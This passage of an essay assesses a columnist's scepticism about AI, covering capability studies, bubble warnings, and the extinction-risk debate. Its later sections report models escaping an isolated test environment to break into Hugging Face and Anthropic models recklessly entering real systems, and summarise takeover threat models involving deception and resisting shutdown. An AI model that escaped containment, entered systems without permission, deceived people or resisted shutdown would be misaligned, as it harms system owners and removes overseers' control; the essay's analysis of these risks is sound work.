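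The model can't have copied the proof, because none existed. A proof is also a helpful example because it consists only of linguistic form, yet a reader can check it without knowing anything about its author's mind. Bender could consistently say that the model didn't understand the geometry, but I doubt anyone could sensibly say it found the proof by chance.

Other results from November 2026 are more favourable to Hiltzik. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more. The models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people. However, two Claude models matched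 a contractor at analysing a data centre.

In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues tested models on 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that some model had got wrong. The five best models got between 96% and 98% right on a single try. When the researchers required consistent answers over repeated tries and close variants of each question, the average fell to 86%. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

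Small error rates like these matter in long tasks. A program that gets each step right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will complete 20 steps without a mistake only about 54% of the time. Hiltzik is therefore still right to advise people to check what chatbots produce, though his opinion of what they can do is too low.

### The crash that didn't come

The print headline of the August 2025 column included the words "prepare for the crash", but the text was more cautious. Hiltzik wrote that investors might face a painful reckoning if AI's promise turned out to be a mirage, and cited a Morgan Stanley estimate that the industry would need about $3 trillion in capital by 2028. Marcus was even more cautious in *Is this the moment when the Generative AI bubble finally deflates?*, where he answered, "Hard to say, but definitely not out of the question".

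GPT-5 did not drive investors away from AI. Two months after Hiltzik's column, Nvidia's market value reached $4.9 trillion, according to American Affairs' *Understanding the LLM Bubble* (2026), which still argues that a collapse is coming. In July 2026, DSHR's Blog (2026) was still listing signs that the bubble was "about to deflate", including economist Torsten Slok's finding that AI accounted for 87% of venture capital funding and nearly half of new investment-grade corporate debt. Bender cites a lower share, 64% of startup funding, for the first half of 2025, though the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

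Hiltzik may still be right about the bubble. He gave no date, and bubbles can last for years. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) reports that the Bank of England and the International Monetary Fund had expressed alarm, and that Altman, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Sundar Pichai of Google had acknowledged a bubble while remaining optimistic about AI. Increased borrowing could also make a crash worse, since lenders would lose money along with shareholders.

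A warning without a date is of limited use to investors. Hiltzik had already said in September 2024 that air was leaking out of the AI bubble, and anyone who sold then would have missed a large rise. A crash would not show that he was right that chatbots do not understand language, because companies that sell equally good models may compete until none of them makes much profit.

### Newton's complaint about sceptics

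The best-known attack on this kind of scepticism, Casey Newton's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, appeared in Platformer eight months before Hiltzik's column. Newton, a journalist, divided critics into those who think that AI "is fake and sucks" and those who think that it is "real and dangerous". He said that the first group took a "phony comfort" in expecting AI to disappear, and that they were "staring at the floor", focusing on what AI did badly while engineers were improving what it could do at its best.

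Newton's main evidence was that people were using AI. ChatGPT had 300 million users a week, and AI had helped to detect tuberculosis from patients' voices and to give a man with ALS his voice back. He also argued that AI had to be effective to cause some of its harms. Amazon's chief security officer had said that hacking attempts against the company had risen from about 100 million a day to 750 million within six or seven months, and Newton blamed generative AI. His weakest argument was that technology companies wouldn't plan to spend a quarter of a trillion dollars on infrastructure in a year unless they had seen something real, but people who think AI is a bubble consider that spending the mistake.

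He directed most of the essay at Marcus, who had made fun of errors by GPT-2 and GPT-3. GPT-4 answered all the same questions correctly. Marcus told Newton that developers had probably trained newer models on his published examples, and that the models still missed slight variations. The study by Kelly and colleagues gives Marcus some support, since the best models became less reliable when the researchers required consistency across variants, though the drop was fairly small.

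In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus replied that Newton had attributed opinions to him that he didn't hold. He expected AGI to come, though not soon and not from scaling alone. He said AI was real, since he used speech recognition and web search almost every day. He also rejected the choice Newton offered, because a stupid system can be dangerous if people use it for propaganda or to aim weapons. He wrote that even a 5% chance that he was wrong about language models was reason enough to start preparing at once.

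Marcus was right that Newton had misrepresented him. Newton conceded in the essay that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly". Other writers also disliked the division into two camps. Karpf, in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, held that AI is real but the hype is manufactured, and Benjamin Riley counted at least nine kinds of sceptic, as Willison (2024) notes in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*. Newton had the stronger argument about where the technology was going. Marcus insisted in his reply that nobody had robustly solved any of the weaknesses he had found in GPT-3, including mathematical reasoning, a claim that now looks badly out of date.

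Neither Newton nor Marcus mentions Hiltzik, but Newton's summary of the "fake and sucks" camp's beliefs fits Hiltzik's August 2025 column better than it fits Marcus. According to that summary, language models only predict words and don't understand concepts, scaling has begun to bring diminishing returns, and Silicon Valley will probably never get its money back. Hiltzik made all of these points, in much the same order. It is more doubtful that he offered anyone comfort, since he was telling readers with money in the stock market to expect a crash.

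## Why does he put present harms before extinction risk, and is his account of the dispute fair?

In August 2025 Hiltzik told readers that AI had disappointed its investors. By October 2026 he was writing for people who feared that AI would soon be powerful enough to kill them. He told them to worry instead about the people who build and run it, and said that talk of extinction distracts from damage the industry is already doing. He is right that companies should answer for what their systems do. But the best available experiments don't support his claim about distraction, and he makes the main study he relies on sound more reassuring than it is.

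### The October 2026 column

The column followed a few weeks of frightening news about AI. Three large AI companies had admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Then Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, put the chance of that happening within ten years at more than 10%. Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had warned of "existential risks to humanity" in a leaked prospectus for its share offering.

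Hiltzik thought the reaction was excessive. He complained that nearly every news site and cable show had "taken the doomball and run with it", and that politicians were rushing to propose laws. He wrote that the warnings "in a sense" distract from present harms, such as job losses and environmental damage from data centres. He also argued that forecasts of extinction can't be tested, that people were responsible for the hacking, and that misleading metaphors had made it sound worse.

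Hiltzik also described two disputes over scientific credit to show that AI does nothing entirely on its own. In one, a mathematician who had worked for years on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow, essentially accused OpenAI of plagiarising his group's work. OpenAI denied it, but said it couldn't rule out that data from the group's use of its products had helped improve its models. In the other, the biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre said his team had already found an enzyme pattern that Anthropic credited to its model Claude, and had revealed the work to Claude while using it as a tool. Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on any user transcripts.

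These disputes matter to the scientists, but they have little to do with extinction risk, because a model that learned mathematics and hacking from people can still do both.

### Do extinction warnings distract people?

Bender and Hanna made a fuller version of the distraction argument in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (Scientific American, February 2024). Their list of present harms is much longer than Hiltzik's and includes wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by software that manages workers, and discrimination in housing and health care. They also describe the poorly paid and often traumatic work of labelling toxic material so that chatbots won't produce it.

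Bender and Hanna also go further than Hiltzik in questioning the motives of people who warn of extinction. In 2023 hundreds of industry leaders signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that compared the risk of extinction from AI to nuclear war and pandemics. Bender and Hanna call this kind of warning a "maneuver" that draws regulators towards imaginary scenarios. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* repeated the accusation in September 2026, and Jarvis's *A glossary for AI cultists vs. us* (2026) claimed that people who warn of doom want unfettered control of the technology for themselves.

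That might describe some executives, but it fits Coxon poorly, who gave up a job at Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The prospectus is also weak evidence of a marketing campaign, since companies selling shares list the ways investors could lose money partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. But even a sincere warning could distract people.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether the warnings distract people in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in PNAS in 2025. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate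 harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe to begin with.

This is good evidence about readers, who are the people Hiltzik was addressing. It is weaker evidence about Bender and Hanna's claim, because a survey respondent can report several worries in a few minutes, but legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited money. In a December 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people take extinction risk seriously, Erich Grunewald examined new policies, internet searches, the Twitter followings of AI ethics advocates and the fundraising of groups that work on current harms. He found no sign that attention to extinction risk had reduced any of them, though he didn't think any one kind of evidence was conclusive. His data also ended long before the panic of September 2026, when safety concerns "completely hijacked" public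 discussion of AI, according to Sinha's *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (2026).

The American midterm elections that November are a more recent test. Politico credited "safety hawks, populists, and child-safety advocates" with uniting against AI companies and their data centres. Jarvis agrees with that account, although he objects to the headline, which called the winners "doomers". If the account is accurate, people worried about extinction and people worried about a nearby data centre helped one another. One election doesn't prove that they always will, but this is the opposite of what we would expect if the distraction argument were right.

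The argument from urgency is better, and it doesn't require anyone to have been distracted. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, Schneier agrees with other writers that more urgent risks deserve more weight, because existing systems are already doing concentrated harm. A person can accept this and still think that AI might be catastrophic one day. The usual reply is that nothing else will matter if everyone is dead. An essay in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) calls all other efforts at resilience "meaningless" in that case, and proposes an international ban on developing more powerful AI. "Meaningless" is too strong, since freeing someone from a wrongful arrest is worth doing whatever happens later. But urgency alone doesn't settle which harm should come first if the later one is much larger and preventing it requires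 acting early.

### What RAND found

Hiltzik takes his objection to forecasting from Michael Vermeer of the Rand Corporation, an American research organisation. Vermeer told readers to think of extinction predictions as "prophecies", because they all involve "critical untestable assumptions" about how events would unfold.

He has a point about the numbers. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that researchers give odds of 10%, 20% and sometimes far more. Nobody can check these odds against a record of past extinctions. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes the complaint that such estimates are only a "gut feeling". The academic review *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) examines the tacit assumptions behind these claims, including those about whether people could control the systems.

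But a confident prediction of safety needs untestable assumptions too. Hiltzik wrote flatly that AI "is not poised to extinguish humankind". That is well supported as a statement about October 2026. Axios cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that current systems weren't capable of causing humanity to lose control. They would need to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown. Hubinger, however, was talking about the next ten years, and the length of the tasks that models can complete has been growing quickly.

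It isn't safe to treat a probability as zero just because it is uncertain. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction would mean 8 million expected deaths among the 8 billion people alive today, without counting anyone not yet born. Someone who rejects that calculation has to explain why the true chance is far lower, or why policy should ignore chances that nobody can estimate well. Both positions are defensible, but calling the forecasts prophecies doesn't establish either one.

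In their 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Vermeer and his colleagues narrowed the question to whether AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would fall short of extinction, leaving about 800,000 alive. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains that an AI would have to adopt extinction as its objective, gain control of the necessary physical systems, get people to help while hiding what it was doing, and then keep running after society collapsed.

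Hiltzik's summary of this work contains an important error. He says the three threats "all require human action", but the passage he quotes from the report describes "significant constraints" on "an actor", and the report doesn't require that actor to be human. Vermeer's first condition is that an AI sets the objective itself. People might have to help, but an AI could deceive them into contributing to human extinction by mistake, so the need for their help would offer little reassurance.

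He also writes that the researchers admitted extinction threats "cannot be ruled out" but "thought they probably should be". That is his interpretation, and it goes too far. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the report called malicious geoengineering "a true extinction threat". ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* says Vermeer himself considers extinction possible but extremely difficult. Vermeer doesn't want to shut down AI research, but he does want stronger safety work and better planning, which he would have no reason to recommend if he had ruled out the threat.

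The report still supports Hiltzik's general scepticism, because it suggests that killing everyone would be very hard even for a capable machine that was trying to. It is less relevant to the arguments that worry many of the people he is answering. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers can't reliably choose what a very capable AI will pursue, and that it could destroy humanity as a side effect of pursuing something else. It would seek resources and prevent people from switching it off, but it wouldn't need to hate them or aim to make them extinct. Hiltzik could reasonably doubt that anyone will build such a system, but he can't refute the argument by showing that deliberate extermination is difficult.

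### Who is to blame for the hacking?

Hiltzik wrote that the systems that had supposedly gone rogue were "still under their handlers' control", and that the handlers had encouraged them and stopped paying attention. His main example was OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. He said OpenAI had disabled safeguards to see what would happen.

The joke leaves out an important precaution. Furze (2026), in *Rogue AI*, explains that OpenAI had relaxed some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and was relying on an isolated environment to keep them off the open internet. The isolation failed and the models got out. OpenAI was certainly responsible, and perhaps negligent, but the models were not under its control in the ordinary sense.

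Anthropic's own incidents fit Hiltzik's explanation slightly better, but still only partly. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company described four cases in which its models entered real systems during tests. It had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration caused by human error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic still judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in those four cases.

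Anthropic was assessing its own product and might prefer an explanation that made the mistake look like a scientific puzzle. But the two findings are compatible, and engineers need both. If a dog bites a visitor because its owner left the gate open, the owner is to blame, but people will still want to know that the dog bites. Better security would have prevented these incidents, but it wouldn't have made the models more careful the next time security failed.

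Hiltzik quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who blames "the humans who failed at engineering safe testing conditions" and objects to stories in which rogue agents escape from their cages and scheme together. Her complaint about language is reasonable, because people can easily read malice into a word like "rogue", and a company might find it convenient to have the public angry at its software. Sinha adds that bad metaphors lead to bad law, and mentions President Trump's suggestion at the United Nations that everyone start calling the technology "super intelligence".

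Even described without metaphors, though, the software entered computers that its operators had no permission to use, and they hadn't told it to. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) rejects "rogue" as an unhelpful anthropomorphism, but also reports that increasingly worried researchers want to slow AI down. Hiltzik uses a metaphor himself when he writes "handlers", a word for people who look after animals or run spies.

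Cal Newport also doubts that superintelligence is coming, but he takes the incident more seriously. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, he treats the attack on Hugging Face as a good example of what to fear in the near future, "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", and says it is entirely avoidable. He thinks the companies' sincere belief in futurist ideas drives much of their irresponsible behaviour. This would have been a stronger argument for Hiltzik, because it counts the hacking itself as a present harm and explains why talk of superintelligence might contribute to it.

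### Jobs, and Hiltzik's books

Hiltzik gives no figures for the job losses he mentions, so it is hard to tell how much his view has changed since 2022, when he dismissed the worry.

In August 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford published a study whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*. It found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. That figure doesn't show how many older workers lost jobs, and employers can produce such a gap by hiring fewer beginners without dismissing anyone. Hiltzik was therefore right to doubt in his 2022 column that AI would soon put half the workforce at risk, and right to say in his 2026 column that some people were already worse off. But "job losses", without qualification, suggests something broader than the study found.

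Bender and Hanna are more specific about work. They say employers lay people off from stable jobs and then rehire them at lower pay to correct the software's output. A count of jobs could miss this entirely, because these people are still employed. Bender and Hanna connect this practice with the 2023 Hollywood strikes, in which writers and actors resisted similar plans.

They also say that AI companies stole training data from artists and authors. Hiltzik has a personal interest in this complaint, since his own books were in Meta's training data. This may have made him angrier at the industry, though that is only an inference and doesn't affect whether the complaint is justified.

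His more general motive is easier to document. In a November 19, 2026 column about Joseph Weizenbaum, ELIZA's creator, he wrote that the power of "the technological elite" was far greater than in Weizenbaum's day. MIT News' *The very first AI chatbot was released in 1966* quotes him as adding that this elite is more determined to make technology serve its own commercial interests. Someone who believes that is likely to focus on the companies behind AI. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is similarly more afraid of people who use AI to oppress or kill others.

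### How he treats the other side

Hiltzik names the people he disagrees with and quotes them accurately, which some critics of "doomers" don't do, and he links to Hubinger's estimate. But he rebuts their conclusions without explaining how they reached them. He notes that Coxon had spent only a few months at Anthropic. He describes Hubinger only as a researcher, although Franzen identifies him as the company's lead on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Readers could easily conclude that two excitable employees had started a panic.

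Hiltzik was more even-handed in September 2024, when he interviewed Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind SB 1047, and let him defend the bill. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophes such as mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it later that month.

In 2026 Hiltzik presents a choice between worrying about machines and worrying about people, but many of those alarmed about AI that autumn would reject that choice. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, told readers of The Nation, a left-wing magazine critical of technology companies, to be afraid and to regulate aggressively. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* leaves open whether AI will cause extinction, but says that AI clearly risks other catastrophes. It asks why society gives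 "ruthless private companies" so much power over the future, a question Hiltzik might also have asked.

The theory of "gradual disempowerment" makes his choice harder still. The essay from Imagining the Digital Future mentions it as a slower route to extinction than the sudden takeover described in *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario. In this theory, companies and governments hand more and more work and decisions to AI because it is cheaper or better, until they no longer depend on ordinary people and nobody can reverse the process. Humans decide on every step, so no machine has to go rogue. It may never happen, since voters and workers could resist long before they lost their influence. But it would begin with lost jobs and powerful companies, which Hiltzik already worries about, and with people delegating important decisions to machines, which Weizenbaum spent decades warning against.
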